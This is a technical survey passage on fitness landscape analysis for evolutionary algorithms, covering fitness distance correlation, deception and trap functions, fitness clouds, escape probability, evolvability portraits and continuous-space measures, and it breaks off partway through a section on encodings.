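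On the three-bit landscape, the mean fitness is 3.125 and the mean distance to 111 is 1.5. The average product of the deviations is −0.4375, and the standard deviations are about 1.27 and 0.87, so

FDC = −0.4375 / (1.27 × 0.87) ≈ −0.40

This makes the landscape "easy", although steepest ascent from half the strings ends at the inferior optimum, 000. FDC also depends on the fitness of that optimum. If 000 had a fitness of 5.9 instead of 4, every steepest ascent would still end at the same string, but FDC would be −0.06 and the landscape would count as "difficult".

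The interaction orders from the analysis of ruggedness explain what FDC detects. If the only global optimum is the string of all 1s, the distance to it is a sum of separate terms, one per bit. Over the whole space, such a sum can correlate only with the single-bit part of fitness, so

FDC = −(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / (σ_F √N)

where aᵢ is the coefficient of bit i. For the three-bit landscape this is −0.875/(1.27 × 1.73), which is again −0.40. Pairs and larger groups of bits affect FDC only by adding to σ_F. The size of FDC therefore cannot exceed √B₁, where B₁ is the single-bit share of the variance. On a typical NK landscape with K = 9, B₁ is about 0.01, so FDC lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The landscape counts as "difficult" however its peaks are arranged.

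FDC nevertheless did well in its first tests. Jones and Forrest report that it correctly classified easy deceptive problems as easy for a genetic algorithm, and difficult non-deceptive problems as difficult. It was also consistent with surprising results on two families of artificial test problems, the Tanese and royal road functions, and it indicated when Gray coding would work better than ordinary binary. In ordinary binary, going from 7 to 8 flips four bits (0111 to 1000), whereas in Gray code neighbouring whole numbers always differ in one bit. *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* calls FDC "a remarkably reliable indicator" on many problems from the literature, even though the measure contains no information about how a genetic algorithm works.

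Studies of genetic programming found similar results. Tomassini, Vanneschi and colleagues (2005) found FDC an adequate measure of difficulty in nearly all the cases they examined in *A Study of Fitness Distance Correlation as a Difficulty Measure*. However, they also built an artificial landscape on which it gives contradictory indications.

### Altenberg's counterexample

Jones found it both encouraging and alarming that a measure could predict a genetic algorithm's performance without taking its operators into account. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, set out to show how this could fail. He aimed to build a problem that FDC and its scatter plot would both class as difficult, but that a genetic algorithm would find easy. The construction has four steps:

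1. Choose the operator. Single-point crossover cuts two strings at the same place and swaps the parts after the cut. Crossing 1100 with 0011 in the middle gives 1111 and 0000.
2. Define a distance that suits it. Let D be the number of places where a string switches between 0 and 1. Crossing a string with its complement (the string with every bit flipped) adds or removes exactly one switch. D is therefore the smallest number of such crossovers that leads to the string of all 1s, which is the global optimum.
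3. Make fitness fall as D rises. A string and its complement have the same D and so the same fitness. Their Hamming distances from the optimum add up to N, so each pair has an average distance of N/2 whatever its fitness, and FDC is zero.
4. Remove the remaining pattern from the scatter plot. Strings close to the optimum cannot have many switches, so Altenberg divided D by its average among strings at the same Hamming distance d, which is 2d(N − d)/N.

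The resulting fitness function is

F = 1 − D · N / (2d(N − d))

with negative values set to 0. The optimum has a fitness of 1, and Altenberg made the string of all 0s slightly worse so that there is only one optimum. On 64 bits, a string with a single 0 has a fitness of about 0.49 if the 0 is at either end, and 0 otherwise. The next-best strings, such as 32 zeros followed by 32 ones, have a fitness of about 0.97 and are halfway across the space. A plot of 40,000 random strings showed no structure that could guide a search to the optimum.

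Altenberg then ran a genetic algorithm with crossover and no mutation, 200 times for each string length:

| Bits | Population | Successful runs | Mean evaluations, successful runs | Share of the space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,000 | 100% | 56,300 | 3 × 10^−3 |
| 32 | 3,000 | 93% | 164,000 | 4 × 10^−5 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 41% | about 1,000,000 | 10^−9 |

The unsuccessful runs converged too early. Once every string in the population has the same value at some position, crossover cannot bring the other value back. Calling the 50-bit problem "easy" is therefore an overstatement, since most runs failed. Still, FDC had put the problem in the same class as random search, which would have to examine half the space on average.

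The same function is hard for a genetic algorithm that uses only mutation. Altenberg's mutation-only runs usually found one of the half-and-half strings, but never the optimum. Zero FDC was a reasonable sign of difficulty for mutation, because Hamming distance is the number of mutation steps between two strings, but it was misleading for crossover.

When Altenberg used D as the distance, FDC was clearly negative and gave the right prediction. This is weak evidence for such distances, because he had designed fitness to fall with D. In a second, less circular test, he started from the optimum and its complement, applied crossover repeatedly, and used the generation in which a string appeared as its distance. Fitness again fell with distance for about the first 100 generations.

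A distance based on the operator is not always available. The offspring that crossover can produce from a string depend on the rest of the population, so no fixed distance represents crossover exactly. Uniform crossover, which takes each bit from either parent at random, can produce the optimum from any complementary pair in one step, so every string would be at a distance of 1 from the optimum. Altenberg's example also concerns only FDC values near zero, and he left open whether FDC could be equally wrong when it is strongly negative or positive.

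### Deception and information landscapes

A trap function is a standard example of deception, in which fitness leads a search away from the global optimum. On ten bits, let fitness be the number of 0s, except that the string of all 1s has a fitness of 11. Except at the optimum itself, fitness then increases with distance from the optimum, and FDC is about 0.98. Steepest ascent reaches the optimum from only 11 of the 1,024 strings, the optimum and its ten neighbours, and ends at the string of all 0s from the rest.

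David Goldberg's 1987 analysis of deception, which Malan and Engelbrecht describe, was specific to genetic algorithms and used schemata, which are sets of strings that share certain bits. In the trap function, strings that begin with 0 have an average fitness of 5.5 and those that begin with 1 about 4.5, so the averages favour the wrong bit. On the three-bit landscape, the averages favour the right bit, with 3.75 for strings that begin with 1 and 2.5 for those that begin with 0. They also favour 1 at the other two positions, by 3.25 to 3. Steepest ascent still goes to 000 from half the strings, so whether fitness misleads a search depends on how the search uses it.

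Whether a problem is deceptive does not determine how hard it is, even for the algorithm that deception was defined for. Malan and Engelbrecht cite work by Stephanie Forrest and Melanie Mitchell, who found that some deceptive problems are easy for a genetic algorithm and some non-deceptive ones are difficult.

Changing the encoding can also make a misleading problem easier. Galván-López and colleagues recount Franz Rothlauf's argument that an encoding randomises the search when small changes to the string often cause large changes to the solution it represents. This makes easy problems difficult, but it makes misleading problems easier, though still difficult. Beaudoin and colleagues found a similar effect when they added neutrality.

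Yossi Borenstein and Riccardo Poli took a different approach in 2005. Their information landscape records only which of two solutions is better, for every pair of solutions. Malan and Engelbrecht describe the procedure:

1. Build a matrix that gives, for every pair of solutions, the probability that the first is superior to the second. One simple rule is to enter 1 if the first is fitter, 0 if it is less fit, and 0.5 if they tie.
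2. Build a second matrix for an ideal landscape that gives a search perfect guidance, so that whichever solution is closer to the optimum is always superior.
3. Measure the distance between the two matrices on a scale from 0 (no misleading information) to 1 (as misleading as possible).

The three-bit landscape has 28 pairs. The seven that include 111 agree with the ideal, since the optimum is always the fitter string. The six pairs of 000 with the other strings disagree completely and add 6 to the total difference, because 000 is furthest from the optimum but fitter than the other six. Ties and smaller conflicts among the remaining 15 pairs add 5, for a total of 11. The average difference is 11/28, or about 0.39, over all pairs, and 11/21, or about 0.52, without the seven that must agree.

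The comparison uses only the order of the solutions, so it does not change if 000 has a fitness of 5.9 instead of 4, whereas that change altered the FDC class. However, 20-bit strings already form about 5.5 × 10^11 pairs, so in practice the matrix has to come from a sample. The method also gives a pair on opposite sides of the space the same weight as a pair of neighbours, although a local search compares only neighbours.

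### Replacing the unknown optimum

FDC, Goldberg's analysis and the information landscape all require knowing the global optimum, and someone who knows the optimum rarely needs to analyse the problem. Malan and Engelbrecht add that a search may not need to find the optimum if the landscape leads it to a good enough solution.

Malan and Engelbrecht propose replacing the global optimum with the fittest solution in a sample. For fitness distance correlation (FDC), the analyst draws random solutions and correlates their fitness with their distance to the fittest one. The same substitution works for information landscapes, and researchers later used both modified measures in continuous spaces. Malan and Engelbrecht state that the result measures how easily a local search could progress towards better fitness, rather than deception.

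The difference matters even on three bits. If a sample contains every string except 111, the fittest string in it is 000. FDC relative to 000 is then −10/24, or about −0.42, almost the same as the true value of −0.40. Both values indicate good guidance, but the first is for guidance toward 000 and the second is for guidance toward 111, the opposite corner of the cube.

On larger problems, calculating fitness-distance correlation (FDC) with the fittest sampled string in place of the true optimum can make opposite landscapes look identical. Take two problems on 100-bit strings. In the first, fitness is the number of 1s. The second is a trap function, where fitness rises with the number of 0s but the optimum is the string of all 1s. The true FDC is −1 for the first and almost exactly 1 for the second. In a random sample of 1,000 strings, the fittest string will have about 66 ones in the first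 problem and about 66 zeros in the second. The correlation between fitness and distance to that string is about −0.3 in both cases. It is this weak in the first problem because the string differs from the optimum in about a third of its bits. The sample has practically no chance of including the string of all 1s, so it contains no evidence that the second landscape is a trap.

Both landscapes allow steady improvement from a random start, so the score of −0.3 is right in that sense. But the score's magnitude depends on how good the best sampled solution is, so the thresholds Jones set for distances to a true optimum may not apply.

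### Fitness clouds and the negative slope coefficient

Measures of local guidance don't require knowing the optimum, because they use only single steps. The basic tool is the fitness cloud, which Sébastien Verel and colleagues introduced in 2003. *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007) describes it as a scatter plot with a parent's fitness on the horizontal axis and its offspring's fitness on the vertical axis. A vertical slice shows which fitness values one step can reach from a given fitness, and a horizontal slice shows the fitness values from which one step can reach a given fitness. Points above the diagonal are improvements.

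The lowest, average and highest offspring fitness form three curves across the cloud. *Local search heuristics* (2007) uses the points where these curves cross the diagonal to divide fitness into four zones. In the lowest zone, every step improves fitness. In the second, the average step improves it. In the third, the average step lowers fitness, although some steps still improve it. In the highest zone, no step improves fitness.

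The paper applied this to every string of an NK landscape with N = 25 and K = 20. By Weinberger's formula, the neighbours of a parent with fitness 0.7 on such a landscape have an expected fitness of about 0.53, close to the overall mean of 0.5.

The table summarises the cloud of the three-bit landscape, using all neighbours of each string.

| Parent fitness | Range of neighbours' fitness | Mean | Share fitter | Share at least as fit |
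|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2–6 | 3.11 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 2–6 | 3.56 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 2–3 | 2.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2–3 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |

Vanneschi and colleagues reduced the cloud to a single number in 2004, in *Fitness Clouds and Problem Hardness in Genetic Programming*. The analyst divides the cloud into vertical bins, finds the average parent fitness pᵢ and average offspring fitness oᵢ in each bin, and joins these points with straight lines. The negative slope coefficient is the sum of the downward slopes:

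NSC = Σ min(0, (oᵢ₊₁ − oᵢ)/(pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ))

A coefficient of 0 indicates an easy problem, where fitter parents always have fitter offspring on average, and more negative values indicate harder problems. Random samples contain few good solutions, so the study sampled with the Metropolis–Hastings method, a kind of random walk that can be set to favour fitter solutions. It tested the coefficient on three standard genetic programming problems. Galván-López and colleagues say the coefficient made this kind of analysis practical on real problems because it does not require a known optimum.

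However, the same cloud can make the landscape look hard or easy, depending on the bins. With one bin for each of the four fitness values on the three-bit landscape, the slopes are 0.44, −1.22 and 0.17, so NSC is −1.22. With two bins, one for fitness 2 and 3 and the other for 4 and 6, NSC is −0.33. If the first bin contains only fitness 2 and the second everything else, the average offspring fitness rises from 3.11 in the first bin to 3.13 in the second, so NSC is 0.

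NSC also has no lower limit, so a value of −1 on one problem and −2 on another does not establish which is harder. On a landscape of independent random values, offspring fitness does not depend on parent fitness, so the line through the bins should be level and NSC should be close to 0, as on an easy problem. In a finite sample, however, random variation makes parts of the line slope downward, which makes NSC negative. Narrower bins make it more negative because they contain fewer points and are closer together.

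NSC also cannot detect a trap that the sample misses. On the 100-bit trap function, the neighbours of a parent with fitness f have an average fitness of 1 + 0.98f, except very close to the string of all 1s. All the slopes that a sample is likely to include are positive, so NSC is 0 even though nearly every climb ends at the wrong optimum.

In *Negative slope coefficient*, Verel, Vanneschi and colleagues (2006) acknowledged several limitations of the measure's original definition and proposed a new one, which they found suitable for several genetic programming problems, including the multiplexer. But any measure based on average offspring fitness can miss rare good offspring. Altenberg cites his own earlier counterexample, in which average offspring fitness did not rise with parent fitness, but the spread of offspring fitness did. The chance of a fitter offspring therefore stayed high, and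 the population evolved quickly.

### Escape probability

A more direct measure is the probability that a step leads to a fitter solution. Lu, Li and Yao used this probability in 2011, in *Fitness-probability cloud and a measure of problem hardness for evolutionary algorithms*. For each sampled solution i, the analyst applies the search operator several times and records the proportion Pᵢ of neighbours that are fitter. A plot of Pᵢ against fitness is the fitness-probability cloud, and the average of all n values is the accumulated escape probability:

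aep = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

Higher values should indicate easier problems. On the three-bit landscape, 001 and 010 each have two fitter neighbours out of three. The strings 011, 100, 101 and 110 each have one, and the two peaks have none. The average is (2/3 + 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 + 0 + 0)/8 = 1/3.

This average contains less information than it may appear to. A pair of neighbours with different fitness is an improvement in one direction only, and a tied pair is an improvement in neither. If every solution has the same number of neighbours, the accumulated escape probability over the whole space is therefore

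aep = (1 − proportion of tied pairs) / 2

On the three-bit landscape, 4 of the 12 pairs are tied, which again gives 1/3. Any landscape of this kind without ties has a value of exactly 1/2, whether it has a single peak or is completely random, so the measure averaged over all solutions depends only on neutrality.

The result therefore depends heavily on the sample. Lu, Li and Yao sampled with the Metropolis–Hastings method. A sample that favours fitter solutions can distinguish a smooth landscape, where good solutions still have fitter neighbours, from a random one, where they have almost none. But two values are comparable only if their samples favour fitness to a similar degree. The plot partly avoids this problem because it keeps the fitness levels separate.

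A search can be slow even when every fitness level offers improvements, as on the long path problems. The size of the improvements matters too. Altenberg cites Ingo Rechenberg's finding that, for a broad class of continuous problems, progress is fastest when about one step in five succeeds. Very small steps succeed about half the time but gain little, while larger steps succeed less often but gain more when they do. Altenberg used the probability of improvement to analyze his counterexample and correctly predicted that crossover could find the optimum and mutation could not. But his samples came from runs of the genetic algorithm, so the analysis took at least as much computation as running the search.

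### Evolvability portraits

Smith, Husbands and colleagues (2002), in *Fitness Landscapes and Evolvability*, also kept fitness levels separate, but used four measures instead of one. For a solution and all its possible offspring, they are:

- Ea, the probability that an offspring is at least as fit as its parent
- Eb, the average fitness of the offspring
- Ec, the average fitness of the best offspring, for example the top quarter
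- Ed, the average fitness of the worst offspring, for example the bottom quarter

An evolvability portrait plots one of these measures against fitness, averaging it over the sampled solutions at each fitness level. Using several measures together can distinguish cases that look the same on one. For example, the average offspring is as fit as its parent on both a plateau and an even slope, but Ea is 1 on the plateau and 0.5 on the slope.

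Smith and colleagues first illustrated the method on three artificial landscapes, each a grid of 100 by 100 points with one peak of height 1 and another of height 0.5. The peaks were separate in the first landscape, connected by a narrow level path in the second, and connected by a broad plateau in the third. All three landscapes had the same correlation length, but at a fitness of 0.5, Ea was nearly 40% with separate peaks, over 60% with the path and over 90% with the plateau.

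They then took 1,000 random solutions from each of 100 NK landscapes per setting, with N = 25 and K between 0 and 24. The slope of Eb decreased as K rose, as expected from its link with autocorrelation. Ea followed two formulas. At K = 0, it is 1 − F for a parent with fitness F. For large K, it is approximately

Ea ≈ 1 − Φ((F − 0.5) · √(K + 1) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ ≈ 0.29 is the standard deviation of a table entry. For a parent with a fitness of 0.6, this gives 40% at K = 0 and about 4% at K = 24. For a parent at 0.4, it gives 60% at K = 0 and about 96% at K = 24. A step on a very rugged landscape is close to a fresh random draw, so ruggedness makes it harder to improve a good solution but easier to improve a poor one, a difference that a single correlation length cannot express.

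Smith and colleagues studied neutrality using NKq landscapes. At a given K, lowering q to add neutrality left the correlation length and Eb unchanged but raised Ea. With K = 12 and a parent fitness of 0.6, about 37% of mutations did no harm when q was 2, compared with about 13% on the standard landscape. At a parent fitness of 0.7, the figures were about 18% and 0%. Smith and colleagues conclude that a search on the neutral landscape is less likely to get stuck.

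Part of this gap comes from the scale of fitness, though. With q = 2, every contribution is 0 or 1, so fitness varies more than on the standard landscape, and a score of 0.6 is only one standard deviation above the mean instead of about 1.7. By the formula for large K, a solution on the standard landscape one standard deviation above the mean has an Ea of about 24%. It is therefore fairer to compare 37% with 24%, which is still a clear difference. Ea also counts offspring that are equal to their parent as well as better ones, so a higher value need not mean more improvements. On a completely flat landscape, Ea is 1 even though no offspring is better than its parent.

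Good solutions are often too rare for random sampling to find. In one robot-control problem, fewer than 0.0001% of random solutions scored above half the maximum, although a search reached that level fairly easily. Smith and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with solutions collected during 100 hill climbs of 1,000 mutations each. In the new portraits, the landscapes ranked in the same order as before.

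The values were not identical, however. Smith, Husbands and O'Shea, in *Characterising Fitness Landscapes Through Evolvability*, report that the K = 6 landscapes looked much more like the K = 0 ones in the hill-climbing sample. They suggest that the hill climber had moved into regions where improvements were more common than average. If so, a portrait from such a sample describes the part of the landscape that this search visits, and a different search could produce a different portrait.

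## Carrying the measures over to continuous spaces

Many of the measures described so far require listing a solution's neighbours, which is impossible when the variables are real numbers because every point has infinitely many. An analyst cannot check them all to confirm a local optimum, let alone list every optimum in the space. Exact ties in fitness also become rare, so a count of neighbours with equal fitness may be zero even on a nearly flat surface.

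The results also depend on the step size and the sampled range, neither of which has to be chosen with single-bit flips. For example, the one-dimensional Rastrigin function has a dip near every whole number. On a walk from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1, the function value switches between falling and rising every five steps. With steps of 0.5, the walk alternates between dips and peaks, so the value switches at every step. With steps of 1, the walk visits only the dips, so the function looks like a smooth bowl.

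Widening the range has a similar effect. Between −5.12 and 5.12, the bumps are almost as high as the bowl they sit in. Between −100 and 100, the bowl is 10,000 high, but the bumps are still about 20.

Researchers usually minimise continuous functions, so in what follows a fitter solution has a lower value of f, and some measures change sign.

### Walks with real-valued steps

Malan and Engelbrecht (2014), in *A progressive random walk algorithm for sampling continuous fitness landscapes*, replaced the full list of neighbours with a rule for drawing one at random. They used a hypercube neighbourhood, in which x′ is a neighbour of x if no coordinate differs by more than ε:

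|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every dimension j

Bosman describes three walks for continuous spaces. The simple random walk has no preferred direction:

1. Start at a random point.
2. For each dimension, draw a random number between −ε and ε.
3. Add these numbers to the current point, record the fitness, and repeat from step 2.

Its steps tend to cancel out. If ε is 1% of the range, then after 1,000 steps a coordinate is typically only about 18% of the range from its starting value.

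The progressive random walk keeps moving the same way:

1. Choose a random sign, plus or minus, for each dimension.
2. For each dimension, draw a random length between 0 and ε and give it that dimension's sign.
3. Add these numbers to the current point, record the fitness, and repeat from step 2.

With the same ε, each coordinate moves 0.5% of the range per step on average, so a 1,000-step walk crosses the range about five times and needs a rule for the boundary. A common rule reflects the step back into the range and reverses the walk's direction in that dimension.

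The Manhattan progressive walk changes one coordinate at a time:

1. Choose a random sign for each dimension.
2. Pick one dimension at random.
3. Move exactly ε in that dimension, in the direction of its sign, record the fitness, and repeat from step 2.

Every step of a Manhattan walk has the same length, which makes slopes easy to calculate, but the walk is less suitable for measuring ruggedness. On a smooth bowl with many dimensions, steps along some coordinates move the walk towards the centre and steps along others move it away. Choosing a coordinate at random for each step therefore gives an irregular series of rises and falls, even though the surface has no bumps.

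Bosman and colleagues used walks of 1,000 steps at two scales. Micro steps are at most 1% of the range in each dimension, and macro steps are at most 10%. For the Rastrigin function, these limits are about 0.10 and 1.02, so a micro walk follows the sides of each dip while a macro walk often jumps from one dip to another. The walk with fixed steps of 1 landed in every dip, but the progressive walk is very unlikely to do so because its step lengths are random.

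A single walk covers little of a large space. Bosman reports that Malan and Engelbrecht considered 2^m walks ideal for m dimensions, the number of possible sign combinations. For 35 dimensions, that would be about 34 billion walks, but they argued that reliable estimates need far fewer.

Other researchers have changed the path itself. *Continuous fitness landscape analysis using a chaos-based random walk algorithm* (2018) reports better coverage than the simple or progressive walk, based on histograms of the points visited. In *Hilbert curves for efficient exploratory landscape analysis neighbourhood sampling*, Pienaar, Bosman and Malan (2024) sampled along a Hilbert curve, a path that visits every cell of a grid by moving between adjacent cells. In 30 dimensions, even a grid with two cells per dimension has about a billion cells, so a sample can include only a small part of the curve.

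### Ruggedness and slope

The first entropic measure (FEM) needs no new formula, because it already uses a range of thresholds for counting a step as flat. Analysts usually report two scores from progressive walks, FEM₀.₀₁ for micro steps and FEM₀.₁ for macro steps. Both run from 0 (smooth) to 1 (maximally rugged), whether f is minimised or maximised.

Because FEM ignores the scale of fitness, it does not measure steepness. Malan and Engelbrecht therefore added two gradient measures, which use the Manhattan walk. For a step from xₜ to xₜ₊₁, the estimated slope is

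g(t) = (f(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ)) / d(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

where d is the Euclidean distance, which here is simply the step size. Over T steps, the average estimated gradient and its standard deviation are

Gavg = (1/T) · Σ |g(t)|

Gdev = √( Σ (|g(t)| − Gavg)² / (T − 1) )

The absolute values prevent rises and falls from cancelling out.

In the nine-value series from the ruggedness examples, 3, 5, 5, 4, 6, 6, 6, 2, 3, the sizes of the changes are 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 4 and 1, which average 1.25. If each step has a length of 0.5, Gavg is 1.25/0.5 = 2.5 and Gdev is about 2.8. A Gdev larger than Gavg indicates that a few steep steps account for much of the change, as on a mostly flat surface with cliffs.

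Bosman and colleagues point out that an algorithm that follows the slope downhill needs some gradient, but very steep slopes can make it overshoot good regions. Each Manhattan step measures the slope along one axis, so Gavg does not estimate the slope in the steepest direction. If the slope is a along each of m axes, the steepest slope is a√m. Both measures also depend on the units of fitness and distance.

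Morgan (2015), in *Analysing and Comparing Problem Landscapes for Black-Box Optimization via Length Scale*, used the same ratio of fitness change to distance, but between any two points instead of only successive ones. For f(x) = 2x the ratio is always 2. For f(x) = 2x² it is 2|x + y|, which varies with the points x and y. Morgan used the distribution of these ratios to describe a problem and compared problems by how much their distributions differed. This method can also compare continuous problems with discrete ones.

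### Neutrality with a tolerance

On a continuous surface, a small tolerance can replace exact ties. The measures M1 and M2, from van Aardt, Bosman and Malan (2017), in *Characterising neutrality in neural network error landscapes*, use a progressive walk:

1. Rescale the fitness values along the walk so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. Divide the walk into overlapping windows of three successive points.
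3. Call a window neutral if its highest and lowest values differ by at most ξ, which is usually 10⁻⁸.

The two measures are

M1 = number of neutral windows / total number of windows

M2 = number of windows in the longest unbroken run of neutral windows / total number of windows

M1 and M2 both run from 0 (no neutrality) to 1 (a completely flat walk). The nine-value series has seven windows of three points, and only the one with three 6s is neutral, so both measures equal 1/7. Three of the series' eight steps are flat, so requiring three equal points is stricter than counting ties between neighbours.

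M1 and M2 can differ when there is more than one flat stretch. If ξ were 0.25 instead, the window 5, 5, 4 would also count as neutral, because its range of 1 is a quarter of the full range of 4. M1 would rise to 2/7, but M2 would stay at 1/7 because the two neutral windows are not next to each other.

A large tolerance can make a gentle slope look like a plateau. On a 1,000-step walk down an even slope, each window covers 0.002 of the rescaled range. With ξ = 0.01, every window would count as neutral, even though fitness falls from its highest value to its lowest. The tolerance of 10⁻⁸ avoids this error, but the rescaling can cause another. If one value on a walk is a billion and the rest lie between 0 and 10, every window without the extreme value counts as neutral.

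van Aardt and colleagues report that the measures agreed with visual inspection of two-dimensional test functions and scaled well to higher dimensions.

### Searchability without a known optimum

In *Characterising the searchability of continuous optimisation problems for PSO*, Malan and Engelbrecht implement their idea of replacing the unknown optimum with the best sampled point. Their version of fitness distance correlation, FDCs, applies the original formula to a uniform random sample, using each point's Euclidean distance to the sampled point with the lowest f. For minimisation, a value near 1 indicates good guidance, because f falls as the search approaches the best sampled point. A value near 0 indicates no guidance, and a negative value indicates misleading guidance. The signs are reversed for maximisation.

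The second measure, information landscape negative searchability (ILns), applies Borenstein and Poli's pairwise comparison to a random sample. The ideal landscape is a sphere function whose value at any point is the squared distance to the best sampled point, x*. ILns is the average difference between the two landscapes over all pairs of sampled points that do not include x*, with ties again scored as 0.5.

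An ILns of 0 means that the point closer to x* is fitter in every comparison. If fitness is unrelated to distance, the closer point is less fit in about half the comparisons and ILns is near 0.5, so values above 0.5 indicate that fitness tends to guide the search away from x*.

Malan and Engelbrecht tested both measures on one-dimensional functions, using 500 random points and averaging over 30 runs.

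| Function | FDCs | ILns |
|---|---|---|
| Straight slope | 1 | 0 |
| V shape | 1 | 0.002 |
| Sphere, x² | 0.97 | 0.002 |
| Rastrigin | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Mountain with a hole at the top | −0.40 | 0.80 |

The hole contains the global minimum, but the surrounding slopes descend away from it. About one random point in eleven falls into the hole, though a sample could miss a much narrower one, as it would miss the optimum of the 100-bit trap function.

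A small sample can give a poor score even to a perfectly bowl-shaped function. Malan and Engelbrecht give the example of x² sampled only at −2, 1 and 2. The fitness values are 4, 1 and 4, and the distances to the best sampled point are 3, 0 and 1, so FDCs is about 0.76. With distances to the true minimum, the correlation would be 1. ILns compares only one pair, −2 and 2. They tie on fitness, but 2 is closer to the best sampled point, so ILns is 0.5.

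FDCs and ILns had a rank correlation of −0.990 across 48 combinations of function and dimension, covering ten functions in up to 30 dimensions. Calculating both therefore adds little information over calculating one. ILns requires about 12.5 million pairwise comparisons for a sample of 5,000 points.

The negative slope coefficient transferred less well. Malan and Engelbrecht generated neighbours with two update steps of particle swarm optimisation, in which points move towards good positions found earlier. The coefficient should be 0 on a straight slope, but it averaged between −3.1 and −8.1, depending on the update rule, so they stopped using it.

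They also tried a simpler measure, the fitness cloud index, which is the share of points that improve after the two updates. On the mountain with a hole, it was 0.93 when each point moved only towards its own best position and 0.43 when all points moved towards the best position in the group. Points must climb the mountain to reach the hole, so the second rule made most of them worse at first even though it led them towards the global minimum.

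### Minima and funnels

Running local searches from many random starts is still the most direct way to count minima in a continuous space. Bosman describes adaptations of Garnier and Kallel's approach in which each search follows the gradient downhill. Two searches rarely stop at exactly the same point, so the analyst uses the Euclidean distance between their end points to decide whether they reached the same minimum.

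Monte Lunacek and Darrell Whitley's dispersion metric, from 2006, looks for funnels without finding any minima. Malan and Engelbrecht describe it in their survey. The analyst draws a random sample, selects the fittest points, such as the best tenth, and calculates

dispersion metric = average distance between pairs of the fittest points − average distance between pairs in the whole sample

The value is negative when good solutions lie close together, as in a single funnel, and positive when they are spread out, which suggests several funnels. The sign means the same thing for minimisation and maximisation as long as the analyst selects the fittest points.

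Suppose x runs from 0 to 1, so two random points are 1/3 apart on average. If the best tenth of the points fill one interval of length 0.1, their average distance is 0.03 and the metric is −0.30. If they are split evenly between two intervals of length 0.05 at opposite ends of the range, their average distance is 0.48 and the metric is 0.15.

The metric can miss funnels that are close together, though. If the centres of the two intervals are at 0.4 and 0.6, the metric is about −0.22, the kind of value expected from a single funnel. In this example the centres must be more than about 0.65 apart for the value to be positive. The metric therefore measures the distance between good regions rather than their number.

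### Distances in high dimensions

FDCs, ILns, dispersion and the matching of minima all depend on some points being clearly closer together than others. But in high dimensions, random points are nearly all the same distance apart. Morgan and Gallagher (2014) examined this problem in *Sampling Techniques and Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Continuous Landscape Analysis*, which Bosman cites as showing that Euclidean distance can be very misleading in such spaces.

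The effect follows from adding up many independent differences. Take two uniform random points in a cube with n dimensions and sides of length 1. In each dimension, the squared difference between them has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. The squared distance is the sum of n such terms, so its mean is n/6 and its standard deviation is √(7n/180). Taking the square root gives a typical distance of about √(n/6), with a standard deviation of

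√(7n/180) / (2√(n/6)) ≈ 0.24

The typical distance grows with n, but the spread stays the same.

| Dimensions | Typical distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 30 | 2.2 | 0.24 | 11% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.24 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 | 12.9 | 0.24 | 1.9% |
| 7,960 | 36.4 | 0.24 | 0.7% |

A small neural network for reading handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, has 7,960 parameters. With so many parameters, nearly all pairs of random settings are about the same distance apart.

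This weakens FDCs even on a perfect bowl. In 7,960 dimensions, with the minimum at the centre of the cube, the best of 1,000 random points is less than 2% closer to the minimum than the average point is. Only about a sixth of the variation in the other points' squared distance to this best point comes from their distance to the minimum, and the rest comes from their direction. FDCs is then about √(1/6), or 0.41, although the correlation with distance to the true minimum would be close to 1.

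Malan and Engelbrecht measured this decline. The sphere function's FDC fell from 0.97 in one dimension to 0.57 in 30, even though they increased the sample from 500 to 15,000 points. Ranking functions by FDC remained informative when the functions had the same number of dimensions. In 30 dimensions, the sphere and three functions with a similar overall shape scored above 0.5, while two functions with several funnels scored 0.06 and 0.01. FDCs should therefore be compared only between problems with the same number of dimensions and similar samples.

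Even then, a low score does not mean that a landscape has several funnels. The quadric function, a sum of squared partial sums of the variables, has only one minimum. It is identical to the sphere function in one dimension, but its FDCs in 30 dimensions was 0.07. Its bowl is much steeper in some directions than in others, so points at the same distance from the minimum can have very different fitness.

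The dispersion metric has a similar problem. For a sphere function in a cube with sides of length 1, the average distance between points is about 0.3 smaller in the best tenth of a random sample than in the whole sample, regardless of the number of dimensions. This difference is 90% of the whole sample's average distance in one dimension but less than 1% of it in 7,960 dimensions.

Telling whether two searches found the same minimum also becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. If both reach the same minimum but their end points differ by 0.001 in every coordinate, those points are 0.0014 apart in two dimensions and 0.09 apart in 7,960. A distance threshold that works in two dimensions would count the end points in 7,960 dimensions as separate minima.

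Morgan repeated the dispersion and fitness distance calculations with other distance formulas and with Lévy walks, which mix many short steps with occasional very long ones. These walks give a wider range of distances than independent random points.

FEM, M1 and M2 do not use distances between random points, and the gradient measures need only the length of each step. Coverage is still a problem for all of them. For example, a Manhattan walk of 1,000 steps in 7,960 dimensions changes only about 940 coordinates, most of them only once.

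### Continuous encodings of a discrete problem

A discrete problem can also have a continuous landscape if an algorithm searches over real numbers and converts them into discrete solutions. Iman, Wei and Ahn (2026), in *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking*, measured how the choice of encoding affects such landscapes. The task was to choose which fingers play each note or chord in a piano piece, and the fitness function penalised awkward fingerings. All the encodings used numbers between 0 and 1:

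- The direct encoding has one number per chord. For a two-note chord there are ten possible pairs of fingers, so the range is divided into ten equal intervals.
- The finger-based encoding has five numbers per chord, one for each finger, and the fingers with the highest numbers play.
- The note-based encoding has one number per note, which selects from the fingers still available.
- Two learned encodings use a neural network trained on real fingerings, which converts either two numbers or one number into a fingering.

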